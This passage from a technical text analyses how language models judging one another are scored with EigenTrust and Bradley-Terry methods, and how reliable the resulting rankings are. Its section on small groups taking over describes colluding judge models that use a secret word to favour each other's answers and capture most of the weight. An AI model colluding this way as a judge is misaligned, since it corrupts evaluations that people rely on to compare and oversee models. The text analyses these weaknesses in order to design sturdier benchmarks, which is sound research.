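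The order of the scores is more informative than the distances between them, because removing self-trust compresses the scores even when nobody is biased. Suppose all three judges agree that the candidates' strengths are 4, 2 and 1. The scores are 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 with self-trust, and 0.429, 0.357 and 0.214 without it. The best candidate loses the most because its own vote was most in its favour. Without self-trust, no candidate can score above one half, since it can't receive more weight than the others have to give. With three or more candidates and full agreement, this compression never changes the order, so B's overtaking A in the example reflects a real difference between self-ratings and peer ratings.

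Deleting the diagonal also leaves some effects of self-judging in place, because judge A's comparisons of itself with B and with C helped determine how far apart it placed B and C. A stricter test drops those comparisons before fitting the strengths.

A judge's preference for sibling models, those made by the same company, needs a separate check. In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) left out every judge made by the same company as the model under test. No ranking changed, and no score moved by more than 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is mildly reassuring, but each ranking had only three models.

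### Do good candidates make good judges?

EigenTrust is better than a plain average only if high-scoring candidates are also better judges. Kamvar and colleagues assumed this for file-sharing networks because people who are honest about the files they provide are probably honest in their ratings too. Chang and colleagues make the same assumption about values and call it a key premise of *EigenBench*, but add that whether it holds probably depends on the trait. Kind models are probably better at judging kindness, but being plainspoken may not make a model a better judge of that trait.

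The premise is doubtful even for facts. In *The Metanym Game*, Nordfors (2026) had each of 12 language models write analogies as paragraphs with gaps, along with several sets of words to fill them. One paragraph described either a bacterium following a chemical trail or a climber on a mountain, depending on the set used. The other models marked each version for accuracy, and Nordfors rated every model separately as a writer and as a judge. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked fifth for the accuracy of its own paragraphs, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked second for accuracy but sixth as a judge.

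Nordfors concludes that this contradicts the premise of *EigenBench* where facts are concerned. The published ratings are more mixed. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between accuracy as a writer and skill as a judge is 0.80, so the premise holds well enough to justify giving weak models' judgements less weight. Among the top eight, the correlation is only 0.33. A model's own score is therefore a weaker guide to its judging among leading models, which are the ones people usually want to rank.

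If the premise is false, the harm depends on how unequal the scores are. Poor weights can't do much damage when the top judge counts for twice as much as the bottom one, but they can do far more when most of the trust goes to a few models.

### What the original EigenTrust did

Kamvar and colleagues designed EigenTrust to help people on a file-sharing network avoid fake or broken files. Each member rates every download as good or bad. A member's trust in another person is the number of good downloads from that person minus the number of bad ones, or zero if the result is negative. The algorithm then divides each member's trust values by their total. Members rate only the people they download from, so there is no self-trust.

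Replacing negative values with zero loses information, because a stranger and a known cheat get the same score. Fan, Liu and colleagues point out in *EigenTrust++* that subtracting bad downloads from good ones also loses information, because someone with 20 good downloads and no bad ones gets the same trust as someone with 10,000 good and 9,980 bad. A Bradley-Terry fit avoids both problems, because losses lower a candidate's strength and the odds depend on the ratio of wins to losses.

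The original algorithm also has pre-trusted members, such as the network's founders, whom the designers have reason to trust. In each round, a fixed share of the weight goes to these members whatever the ratings say:

t = (1 − a) tT + a p

Here a sets how much weight goes to the pre-trusted members, and p divides it among them. Kamvar and colleagues call these members essential because they guarantee convergence and break up groups of malicious members who vouch for one another.

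In simulations where 40% of members were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were bad when people chose sources at random, compared with about 10% when they used EigenTrust. Without pre-trusted members, however, forming a group greatly raised the malicious members' scores. Attackers also did better when some of them behaved well to earn trust, then passed it to partners who supplied only bad files.

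### Why a small group can take over

The rotating judgeship shows why pre-trusted members matter. Suppose two of ten judges collude. Each honest judge gives the pair 10% of its weight, half what an equal split would give, and each colluder gives the pair 99%. Once a colluder becomes the judge, the pair keeps the position for 100 prompts on average, while the honest judges keep it for only 10. The pair therefore judges 100 of every 110 prompts, which gives it a combined score of 0.91.

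In general, if honest judges give colluders a share h of their weight and colluders give honest judges a share c, the colluders' total score is h / (h + c). The number of colluders affects this total only by changing these shares. A plain average would have given the pair 0.28, so EigenTrust makes this attack much more effective. Giving 15% of the weight to pre-trusted honest judges in each round would lower the pair's score to 0.35.

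Honest disagreement can have the same effect. If two camps of models sincerely prefer their own style, the small weights they give each other determine which camp scores higher. In the example, raising the colluders' weight on the others from 1% to 5% lowers the pair's score from 0.91 to 0.67. Weights that small are hard to estimate, so a matrix with two nearly separate camps needs separate results for each camp.

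Later researchers found more weaknesses. Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, rejects the claim that EigenTrust resists collusion. In his simulations, a user who created 50 fake accounts and exchanged praise with them more than doubled his own reputation, and even one fake account helped. He also warns that pre-trusted members have so much power that the role invites corruption. Fan and colleagues tested EigenTrust with members who share good files but sometimes give dishonest ratings. When 40% of those members' ratings were dishonest and 10% to 30% of all members were malicious, EigenTrust led to more bad downloads than choosing at random.

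*EigenBench* is less exposed to some of these attacks. The researchers choose which models take part, so nobody can add thousands of fake accounts, and the judges aren't told which model wrote each answer. But its standard version has no pre-trusted members, and a model could still identify itself by putting a recognisable signal in its answers.

Chang and colleagues tested this with GPT 4.1 Mini. They started with three ordinary personas and added up to five colluders, which were told to use a secret word and to prefer answers containing it. The colluders' scores rose quickly as their number grew, while the ordinary personas' scores barely changed relative to one another. But the researchers had fixed the average of those three scores, so the result doesn't show how much weight the three lost as a group. The colluders also didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues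 expect that a more forceful prompt would let them dominate once they were a majority. By the calculation above, a loyal enough minority could also dominate.

### Adding models to the group

Even without collusion, adding a model can change the other models' scores. The table gives the full results of the test from the previous section, in which Chang and colleagues added two Claude models to a group of four and rescaled the original four scores.

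| Group | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4 | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1564 | 1482 | 1501 | 1424 |
| With Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1565 | 1484 | 1499 | 1423 |
| With Claude 4 Sonnet | 1575 | 1477 | 1486 | 1428 |
| With both | 1574 | 1487 | 1478 | 1428 |

Most scores moved by 10 points or less, but Grok 4 fell from 1501 to 1478, below GPT 4.1. The order of these two models therefore depended on which others were in the group. A ranking of models with close scores should include the list of judges used to produce it.

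The third row of this table may contain an error. Elsewhere in the paper, Chang and colleagues give scores for the same five models, using the same source of prompts. Rescaled the same way, those scores match the third row to within a point, except that GPT 4.1 and Grok 4 are swapped. One of the two tables probably has them the wrong way round. If the error is in this one, almost all of Grok 4's decline happened when Claude 4 Sonnet joined, whereas Chang and colleagues describe a steady decline.

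### Adding people as judges

People can judge the models without being candidates themselves. They have rows in the trust matrix but no columns, so EigenTrust can't work out how much their rows should count. Chang and colleagues solve this by giving each person a fixed share of the weight in every round, as the original algorithm did for pre-trusted members. With one person, whose row is h and whose share is p, the equation becomes

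t = (1 − p) tT + p h

Suppose a person gives our three assistants weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and we set p to 0.2. The scores change from 0.412, 0.392 and 0.196 to 0.378, 0.365 and 0.257. The new scores are almost the same as a mix of 80% of the old scores and 20% of the person's row. The person's weights also change which models' rows count most, but that has little effect here because the rows are similar.

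Chang and colleagues tried this with six models and two people, varying each person's share. The scores from the models alone mostly lay between the two people's own scores, so adding one person moved the combined scores in a different direction from adding the other. Choosing the shares means deciding whose view of kindness should count, which can't be determined from the comparisons. Whoever chooses the shares should publish them with the scores.

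### Weighting judges by agreement

Two methods from 2026 weight judges by how they judge, not by how well they perform as candidates. Apartsin and Aperstein give each judge a weight proportional to its average agreement with the rest of the panel. They tested this on 13 models answering science and reasoning questions with known answers, and compared each ranking with the true order.

| Method | Rank correlation with true order |
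|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 |
| Judges weighted by agreement | 0.92 |
| Questions weighted by how well they separate models | 0.94 |
| Both weights | 0.95 |

Weighting the questions helped more than weighting the judges, because nearly half of the questions hardly separated the models. Weighting the judges is mainly useful as protection against bad judges. On a separate set of 900 answers with reference scores, weighting the original four judges raised the correlation with those scores only from 0.238 to 0.246. When Apartsin and Aperstein added three broken judges (one random, one that always gave the same mark and one that preferred worse answers), the correlation fell to 0.126 for the plain average but only to 0.228 for the weighted one.

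The protection fails if the bad judges agree with one another. With four good judges and five that shared a systematic error, the five became the consensus and the ranking reversed. Language models often share errors (see "Fitting several judges at once").

Nordfors also uses agreement, but only for facts. His method subtracts each judge's average mark, then finds one number for each judge and one for each paragraph so that their products come as close as possible to the adjusted marks. A judge gets a high number, and therefore more influence, if its marks follow the pattern shared by other judges with high numbers. This is circular, like EigenTrust, but the quality of a judge's own writing doesn't affect its influence.

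The estimates can be unstable. Across three runs, one judge's rating was 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01. In the third run, the pattern the judges shared was only 1.29 times as strong as their largest disagreement, which was too weak for the method to identify reliably. Nordfors therefore pools the three runs.

For matters of taste, such as the beauty of an analogy, he rejects weighting judges by agreement. Competent judges of a fact agree because they know the truth, but judges of beauty may agree only because they share a convention, in which case the method would reward conformity. He weights those judges by consistency instead. Every judge marks the answers alongside a reference answer with a fixed mark, and a consistent judge keeps the other answers in much the same order when that mark changes. This identifies careless judges, but not those who consistently apply a strange idea of beauty.

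Judging kindness is more like judging beauty than like answering a question with a known answer, so his objection applies. EigenTrust weights each judge by how other judges rate its answers, so it doesn't reward agreement directly. But if most models share a narrow standard of kindness, they will probably both follow it in their answers and favor it when judging, so a model can still gain weight by conforming.

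A plain average is the safest default for contested values, since it needs no assumption about who judges well. Margalit and colleagues averaged the marks each model received from its peers, with equal weights, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these averages correlated with accuracy at 0.87. Computing EigenTrust scores as well takes almost no extra work. If the two disagree, the next step is to find out which judges' rows cause the difference.

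### Eigenvectors and Bradley-Terry strengths

Eigenvectors can also produce Bradley-Terry strengths from a table of wins, but this does not make EigenTrust scores strengths. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, scores each page by the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. For comparisons, the random walk moves from a candidate to one of those that beat it, with probability proportional to the number of times each did so.

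A lost 16 of judge A's 90 comparisons, 10 to B and 6 to C. The walk therefore goes from A to B with probability 10/16 and from A to C with probability 6/16.

| Candidate | Losses | Share of the walk | Share divided by losses, with C set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0.381 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 0.357 | 2 |
| C | 44 | 0.262 | 1 |

The last column gives judge A's strengths exactly. *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model* (Selby, 2024) proves that this method always recovers the strengths when the model fits the results perfectly. We have to divide by losses because the walk leaves every candidate at each step, even one that rarely loses. The shares before division are the 0.38, 0.36 and 0.26 that Frauen and colleagues' version of Rank Centrality gave earlier.

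The original Rank Centrality avoids the division by letting the walk stay where it is, so it spends more time on candidates that seldom lose. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) found that the method's errors were practically the same as those of maximum likelihood on data simulated from the Bradley-Terry model. On real results that don't fit the model perfectly, the two methods can give different answers. Selby also notes that the link no longer holds if the walk sometimes jumps to a random candidate, as it does in Google's version.

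In the table of wins, A's entries record which candidates one judge preferred to A. In the trust matrix, each row comes from a different judge, and A's row records A's judgement of every candidate. A walk on the table of wins moves from a loser to a winner, while a walk on the trust matrix moves from a judge to the model it rates highest.

We can see the difference by counting moves. When the Bradley-Terry model fits a table of wins perfectly, the walk goes from A to B as often as from B to A, and the same holds for every other pair. In the rotating judgeship, over 51 prompts, the position passes from A to B 6 times and back 5 times, from B to C 5 times and back 4 times, and from C to A 4 times and back 3 times. Each pair has one extra move, in the direction A to B to C to A. Dividing the scores by any quantity won't turn them into strengths that describe these judges, because judge A prefers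 assistant A to B at 2 to 1 while judge B prefers B to A at 2 to 1, and no single pair of strengths could describe both judges.

If all the judges have the same row, the EigenTrust scores equal that row. If there are also no ties, each score is the corresponding shared strength divided by the total of the strengths. The scores behave less like strengths as the judges disagree more.

### What an EigenBench Elo score means

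*EigenBench* reports its results on a scale that looks like the one used for chess:

Elo = 1500 + 400 × log10(N t)

Here N is the number of models and t is the model's consensus score. In the example, A gets 1537, B 1528 and C 1408. A gap of 100 points means the higher-scoring model has 1.78 times the trust of the other, not that it has a 64% chance of winning a direct comparison.

The gap can be much larger than the judges' direct preferences justify. Suppose two judges count equally. The first gives candidates X, Y and Z weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. X's average weight is 0.41 and Y's is 0.09, a gap of 263 points. On an ordinary Elo scale, X would beat Y 82% of the time. But the first judge prefers X to Y 89% of the time and the second only 20%, so X's average win rate against Y is 54%. The second judge clearly prefers Y to X, but it gives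 both so little weight that its preference hardly affects the ratio of their average weights.

The gap can also be too small. In the previous section, the *EigenBench* formula for ties turned a 100-point lead in strength into a 56-point gap in weight. Counting the direct comparisons shows how often judges prefer one model to another.

Because 1500 marks an average share of the trust, a score also depends on who else is in the group. Chang and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 1530 to 1543 when Claude 3.5 Haiku joined. Haiku scored well below the others, and the lower average accounts for about 12 of the 13 points, so the rise is weak evidence that one Claude model favours another.

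## How far the numbers can be relied on

Judge A's 90 comparisons give assistant A an estimated strength four times assistant C's. Another 90 comparisons by the same judge would give a somewhat different ratio, and the standard error estimates how much the ratio would typically vary.

### The standard error of a difference

A comparison tells us most about a gap in log-strength when its outcome is hard to predict. If the chance of a win is p, each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the information about the gap. For a pair compared n times, the standard error of the log-strength difference is therefore

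SE = 1 / √( n p (1 − p) )

Judge A compared A with C 30 times, and p is 0.8, so those comparisons supply 30 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4.8 units of information. Alone, they would give a standard error of 0.456 for the log of the ratio and a 95% interval of 1.6 to 9.8 for the ratio itself.

The comparisons with B also provide indirect evidence about the gap between A and C. A against B and B against C each supply 30 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 6.67 units. The indirect estimate adds the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps, so its variance is the sum of their variances, 1/6.67 + 1/6.67 = 0.30, which is equivalent to 1/0.30 = 3.33 units. Direct and indirect evidence together supply 8.13 units, and the standard error falls to 1/√8.13 = 0.351.

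The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.351 gives 0.70 and 2.07, or ratios of 2.0 and 8.0. So after 90 comparisons, A is between two and eight times as strong as C. The indirect evidence counts only if odds multiply along a chain.

For two evenly matched candidates who are compared only with each other, Kovuru and Jannu calculate a 95% margin of error of 681/√n Elo points, where n is the number of comparisons. That is 68 points after 100 comparisons and 22 after 1,000. A 10-point margin requires about 4,600.

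### Intervals belong to differences

Only ratios of strengths affect the predictions, so a single strength has no standard error until we fix the scale. The same 90 comparisons give different intervals under two common conventions:

| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's strength set to 1 | 4 (2.0 to 8.0) | 2 (1.06 to 3.8) | 1 (exact) |
| Product of strengths set to 1 | 2 (1.36 to 2.95) | 1 (0.70 to 1.43) | 0.5 (0.34 to 0.74) |

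C isn't really known perfectly in the first row. Its uncertainty has moved into the other two intervals.

To compare two candidates, we need the interval for the ratio of their strengths. In the second row, the interval for the ratio of A to B is 1.06 to 3.8 on either scale. It excludes 1, which is evidence that the judge prefers A, even though the separate intervals for A and B overlap.

That interval also depends on the correlation between the two errors. Kovuru and Jannu publish a range of ranks for each agent, which they find by drawing every rating separately from its own distribution. Ignoring the correlations in this way tends to make the ranges too narrow on their scale, although they say it errs towards wider ones. The average rating is fixed, so if one rating is too high, the others must be too low on average. In their example with 211 votes, the top agent comes first in 97.3% of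 draws, or about 96% when the correlation is included. With the correlation included, the agent's lead of 90 Elo points over the second agent has an interval of roughly −9 to 188.

A ranking of many candidates depends on all the intervals being right at once. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) widen the intervals so that there is a 95% probability that every one contains its model's true score. A model's approximate rank is then 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Several models can share first place under this rule, and often the data don't justify separating them.

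### When verdicts repeat one another

Suppose the 90 comparisons in the running example are really 45 independent verdicts, each recorded twice. The fitted strengths stay the same, but every standard error should be √2 times as large. The corrected interval for A over C is 1.5 to 10.6 instead of 2.0 to 8.0. For A over B it is 0.8 to 4.9, which includes 1, so we can no longer tell which of them the judge prefers.

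The formula above gives model-based errors. It takes the Bradley-Terry model and the independence of the verdicts for granted, so it can't detect duplicates.

Cluster-robust errors, also called sandwich errors, are computed from the residuals, which are the actual outcomes (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the fitted chances of a win. We add up the residuals within each cluster of related verdicts before squaring them. Positive and negative residuals mostly cancel within a cluster if the verdicts are independent, but they add up if the verdicts repeat one another, which makes the standard error larger. If every verdict is duplicated exactly, each cluster's sum is twice a single residual and its square is four times as large. There are half as many clusters as verdicts, so the variance is double what it would be if we treated the verdicts as independent, as it should be.

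The bootstrap draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original data contains, then refits the model. It repeats this about a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the refitted values form the interval.

Chiang and colleagues compared a bootstrap with sandwich standard errors on simulated votes and chose the sandwich because its intervals were narrower in large samples. Their simulated intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. With a large sample, both methods can also estimate uncertainty correctly when the model is wrong, but the score at the centre of the interval may then be misleading (see "Checking whether one strength per candidate is enough"). Neither method corrects a pooled fit that ignores differences in sharpness between judges.

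### Which unit to resample

Everything depends on choosing the right cluster. Two designs from 2026 make different choices, and both have good reasons.

In *CoArena*, many users vote and each task is submitted once. Kovuru and Jannu cluster on the judge, because one person's leanings affect all of that person's votes. Clustering on the task would put a single vote in each cluster and change nothing. They publish an interval only when there are more judges than fitted parameters. If three people had cast all 211 votes in their example, they would publish none.

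In *RankJudge*, the same 21 language-model judges assess every pair of conversations. Tang and colleagues cluster on the pair because many judges can get the same ambiguous pair wrong. Their model also fits a difficulty rating for each pair, which already accounts for mistakes that all the judges share. Clustering adds protection against subtler patterns, such as related judges failing on the same pairs.

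A useful rule is to resample whatever would be different if someone repeated the study. A second run of *EigenBench* would use the same models and new prompts, so the natural unit to resample is the prompt, together with all its answers, criteria, orders and judges. Resampling pairs of answers isn't quite enough, because Chang and colleagues allow one answer to appear in two comparisons. Resampling single verdicts is much worse, and would make the intervals four times too narrow if all 16 verdicts on a pair of answers agreed perfectly.

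Resampling judges makes sense when they represent a larger population, such as the users of a website. It works badly for eight models that judge one another, because drawing a judge twice would also duplicate a candidate. Leaving out one model at a time and rescaling the remaining scores is a simpler way to see how much the scores depend on which models are in the panel.

An interval computed by resampling doesn't account for choices that stay the same in every resample, such as which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in *RankJudge* and came second as a judge, with 1867 ± 65 Elo points. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order.

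### From strengths to consensus scores

Uncertainty in the strengths carries over into the trust matrix. If judge A's 90 comparisons are independent, the 95% intervals for the scores in its row are about 0.43 to 0.70 for 0.571, 0.18 to 0.42 for 0.286, and 0.08 to 0.23 for 0.143.

It then enters the consensus score twice, because judge A's row affects both the candidates' scores and how much judge A itself counts. The safest method is to repeat the whole calculation on each resample:

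1. Draw prompts with replacement, keeping everything that belongs to each prompt together.
2. Refit every judge's strengths and tie parameter, with the same regularisation as in the main fit.
3. Rebuild the rows and recompute the EigenTrust scores.
4. Record the scores, the ranks and the differences between candidates.

In the example from "Combining the rows into one score", assistant A finished with 1537 Elo points and B with 1528. Suppose each of the three judges made 90 independent comparisons. By a linear approximation, the 95% interval for A's lead of 9 points runs from about −75 to 92, and A would finish ahead of B in only about 58% of resamples. The 270 comparisons are therefore weak evidence for ranking either assistant above the other.

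Some resamples will leave a judge with an undefeated candidate, especially when each judge has seen little of each model. The largest *EigenBench* run has 140,000 comparisons, but they are divided among 37 judges, with 16 verdicts for each reading of a pair of answers, so each judge has only about 13 readings involving any given model. Percentiles of the weights are safer here than averages of the log-strengths, because a weight stays between 0 and 1 even when a log-strength is infinite.

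### EigenBench's stability test

Chang and colleagues used this 37-model run to measure how scores settle as data accumulate. They drew two samples of s comparisons with none in common, computed consensus scores from each, and added up the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. They did this 20 times for each sample size. The average distance closely followed

distance = 10.758 × s^−0.528

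Because the scores sum to 1, a distance of 0.05 means a model's score typically differs by 5% between the samples. If the errors are normally distributed, two equally noisy estimates differ on average by 1.13 times the standard error of either one. We can therefore convert each distance into a rough margin of error for a single score.

| Comparisons in each sample | Distance | 95% margin, in Elo points |
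|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.10 | ±30 |
| 26,000 | 0.05 | ±15 |
| 70,000 | 0.03 | ±9 |
| 150,000 | 0.02 | ±6 |
| 550,000 | 0.01 | ±3 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because two separate samples can't each exceed half the data. Halving the distance takes about 3.7 times as many comparisons. By this formula, separating two models that are 10 points apart would take roughly 110,000 comparisons, because the difference between two scores is noisier than either score.

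These figures are probably too optimistic. The samples shared no comparisons, but they used the same 2,000 prompts and mostly the same answers. At 70,000 comparisons, each sample would contain about half of the 16 verdicts on nearly every pair of answers, so an unusually good answer would raise the same model's score in both samples. The exponent is not evidence against this problem, because a random split of single comparisons should give a value near −0.5 however strongly the verdicts depend on one another.

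If all 16 verdicts always agreed, the margin at 70,000 comparisons would be ±36 points instead of ±9, and every sample size in the table would have to be 16 times as large. The true margin is probably between the two. Splitting the prompts in half and comparing the scores from each half would give a better estimate without new data.

In *RankJudge*, Tang and colleagues report that a ranking based on a random tenth of the results had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the full ranking. Some agreement is expected because the sample is part of the full data, and most of the order is easy to recover because the judges are spread over nearly 1,200 Elo points. The order of judges next to each other in the ranking can still be uncertain.

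### How few votes can change first place

A standard error describes how much a score would vary from one random sample to another. We can also check whether a result depends on a handful of the comparisons already collected. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two language models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to see whether the leader changed.

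| Data | Judges | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (web applications) | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
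| MT-bench (80 set questions) | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the largest residuals, so they move the scores most. Removing the two votes moved that version past another version of GPT-4 into first place.

Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and carefully written questions make MT-bench more robust. They may be right, but MT-bench also has only six models, so each pair gets a far larger share of the votes. The percentage of votes that must be removed to change a ranking is also hard to compare between data sets of different sizes. In an even contest between two models, a lead that is just significant at the 5% level is about 2√n more wins than losses. Removing 2% of 10,000 votes would erase it, and so would removing 0.2% of a million. A tiny percentage therefore doesn't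 prove that a leaderboard is worthless. In judge A's record, B overtakes A only after 15 of the 90 comparisons are removed, even though the interval for A's lead barely excludes a tie.

Losing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader of Chatbot Arena kept its place in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders of all the other data sets kept theirs in every trial. Ranks that take intervals into account were also harder to change, but removing just 29 votes still changed the set of models sharing first place on Chatbot Arena.

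Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test from removing votes to reversing and adding them. On the same Chatbot Arena data, their search needed 5 removals, 3 reversals or 9 additions to change the leader. Huang and colleagues had changed it with 2 removals, so these searches don't always find the smallest set of votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tested a stricter requirement, that the challenger's whole interval lie above the other model's, and meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average.

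Removing a whole model can change the rankings more. Removing the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. The same test on MT-bench removed 30% of the votes but changed no ranks.

Deleting influential votes to "clean" a ranking would be a mistake, because an upset can be a sincere judgement. Oyarhoseini and colleagues instead recommend reporting more cautiously, collecting more comparisons of the models concerned, or delaying the update.

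### What to publish beside a score

The most useful addition is a table of differences between candidates, with an interval for each and the share of resamples in which one finished ahead of the other. For the three assistants, the entry for A and B would read "9 points, −75 to 92, ahead in 58%". Readers can then see that first place is undecided, which they couldn't tell from the scores 1537 and 1528 alone. If there are too many candidates for this table, a range of ranks for each is a reasonable substitute.

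Researchers should report the number of comparisons and how many prompts, pairs of answers and judges they came from. They should also state which unit they resampled, how they fixed the scale, and how they treated ties and undefeated candidates. Kovuru and Jannu also propose publishing a count of the votes they exclude for each reason, such as a model's name appearing in its answer.

When the race is close, a report can usefully include the smallest number of votes whose removal is known to change the leader. If the raw verdicts are public and each is labelled with its prompt, answers, order and judge, anyone who doubts the intervals can recompute them with a different unit.

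## What a score says, and whether it tracks anything outside the judges

A narrow error bar means a second run with the same judges would probably give a similar score. It doesn't show that the score measures kindness, because judges with a shared bias would also give similar scores in both runs.

### Which numbers can be compared

| Number | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ratio | One judge's odds of preferring one candidate to another, leaving out ties | Judge A prefers assistant A to C at 4 to 1 |
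| Trust weight | The chance that one judge would pick the candidate as the best of the group, if Luce's axiom holds | 0.571 for assistant A |
| Consensus score | The candidate's share of the whole panel's trust | 0.412 for assistant A, or 1537 Elo points |

Within one fit, we can compare any two candidates on any of these numbers. We can also compare the weights two judges give the same candidate, provided both judged the same group. However, a sharper judge will give more extreme weights even if both rank the candidates in the same order.

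Strengths from separate fits can't be compared directly because, as *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) notes, their scale is arbitrary. Suppose assistant A has a strength of 4 in one fit and a new assistant, D, has a strength of 6 in a second. This doesn't make D stronger than A. But if assistant C appears in both fits, with a strength of 1 in the first and 2 in the second, it can serve as an anchor. A is four times as strong as C and D is three times as strong, so A is stronger than D.

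That calculation works only if both fits use the same judge, criterion and kind of prompt, and if odds multiply along a chain. A second anchor provides a check. Assistant B is twice as strong as C in the first fit, so if it is five times as strong in the second, something besides the scale has changed.

Comparing consensus scores requires shared judges as well as shared candidates, because changing the panel changes what the score measures. In Margalit and colleagues' method, each group of models supplies both the questions and the judges, so they acknowledge that comparing separate runs requires shared anchors, shared questions or some other calibration.

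Scores on different criteria aren't directly comparable, even though they use the same Elo scale. In *EigenBench*, Kimi K2 scored 1603 on deep ecology, ranking first of eight models, and 1493 on universal kindness, ranking fourth. The 110-point difference has no clear meaning, and it doesn't show that the model is more ecological than kind. The spread of the scores depends on how much the models differ on each criterion and how often the judges declare a tie.

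### What a high score leaves open

A model's score is only relative to the rest of its group, so a score above 1500 is not a pass mark. Tracking progress over the years therefore requires keeping some old models in the group.

The gap between two models' scores measures how reliably the judge prefers one to the other, not how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that the Bradley-Terry model gives equal importance to any two improvements that produce the same choice frequencies, however different their real significance. Suppose a judge prefers one model to another 80% of the time because its answers end a little more warmly, and prefers a third model to a fourth 80% of the time because the fourth often ignores signs that a user is in danger. Both gaps are 241 Elo points. We have to read the answers to find out how much each difference matters.

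Rare bad behaviour hardly affects the score. Chang and colleagues describe their scores as measuring "average-case alignment" and distinguish this from research on rare but catastrophic failures. If a model won half its comparisons, and one in every thousand of its answers then became so cruel that it always lost, the model's win rate would fall from 50% to 49.95%, a drop of about a third of an Elo point. Finding such failures requires prompts designed to provoke them and a count of how often they occur.

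### Recovering a known order

The most direct test of a judging method is to use it where the right order is known. Chang and colleagues did this with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged one another's choices without the answer key. If two models had chosen the same option, the comparison counted as a tie; otherwise the judge picked one of the two options as correct.

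The consensus ranking put 93 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order as their accuracy on an online leaderboard. Kendall's rank correlation is 0.77, and Spearman's, which is usually higher, is 0.90. Chang and colleagues calculate that a random ranking would match the leaderboard this closely about once in 200,000 tries.

A random ranking is easy to beat, though, when accuracies range from 31% to 84%. Eleven of the 12 misordered pairs were among the nine most accurate models, and within that group Kendall's correlation is only 0.39. Kimi K2 was third by accuracy but the method ranked it eighth, while Qwen3 Next 80B was fourth by accuracy and ranked first. The method separated strong models from weak ones very well but was much less reliable among the strong ones. Comparing it with a simple majority vote on each question would show how much its extra complexity adds.

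The scores preserved the order of the models better than the distances between them. Consensus scores ran from 0.048 to 0.076, a range of 79 Elo points. If a judge had known every answer and the models' errors had been independent, the range would have been about 429 points, because when exactly one of the best and worst models was right, the odds that it was the best would have been about 12 to 1. The *EigenBench* formula for ties, which flattens the weights in a large group, would have cut this range roughly in half. Most of the remaining shrinkage probably comes from judges that didn't know the answer and from questions on which both models were wrong.

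Levine (2026), a co-author of *EigenBench*, summarises this result as "Works for facts and values" in slides for a talk, *Measuring AI Values*. The test supports the claim about facts, but there is a reason to doubt that it carries over to values. Models that solve a science question correctly all reach the same answer, while independent mistakes are spread over three wrong options, so agreement on such a question is evidence of being right.

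Even for facts, this fails when models make the same mistakes. The judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tended to label items "contradiction" incorrectly. This mistake made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine got wrong, although "contradiction" was the correct label for only 16.5% of items.

Models can agree about kindness simply because they learned the same idea of it from similar training. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It compared ten models from different families and countries and found nearly identical value preferences, with correlations of about 1.0.

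The results from Margalit and colleagues also look weaker on questions without known answers. Their peer marks tracked accuracy closely on two benchmarks with known answers. For open-ended questions that the models wrote, one of the researchers marked 540 answers by hand, and these marks had a correlation of 0.52 with the peers' average marks. Some of this drop is due to comparing single answers, which are noisier than a model's average over hundreds of questions. The correlation is also only a rough estimate of how well peers judge open-ended answers, because it depends on one person's marking.

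### Comparing models with people

Human judgement is the closest thing to an answer key for values. Chang and colleagues asked seven people to judge the kindness of the same eight models, then turned each person's verdicts into a row of weights. The distance between two rows is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. On average, this distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models can approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate each other's.

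The printed formula for the human average includes each person's distance to themselves, which is always zero. Leaving out those seven zeros raises the average from 0.3133 to about 0.366, so people were closer to the models than to one another.

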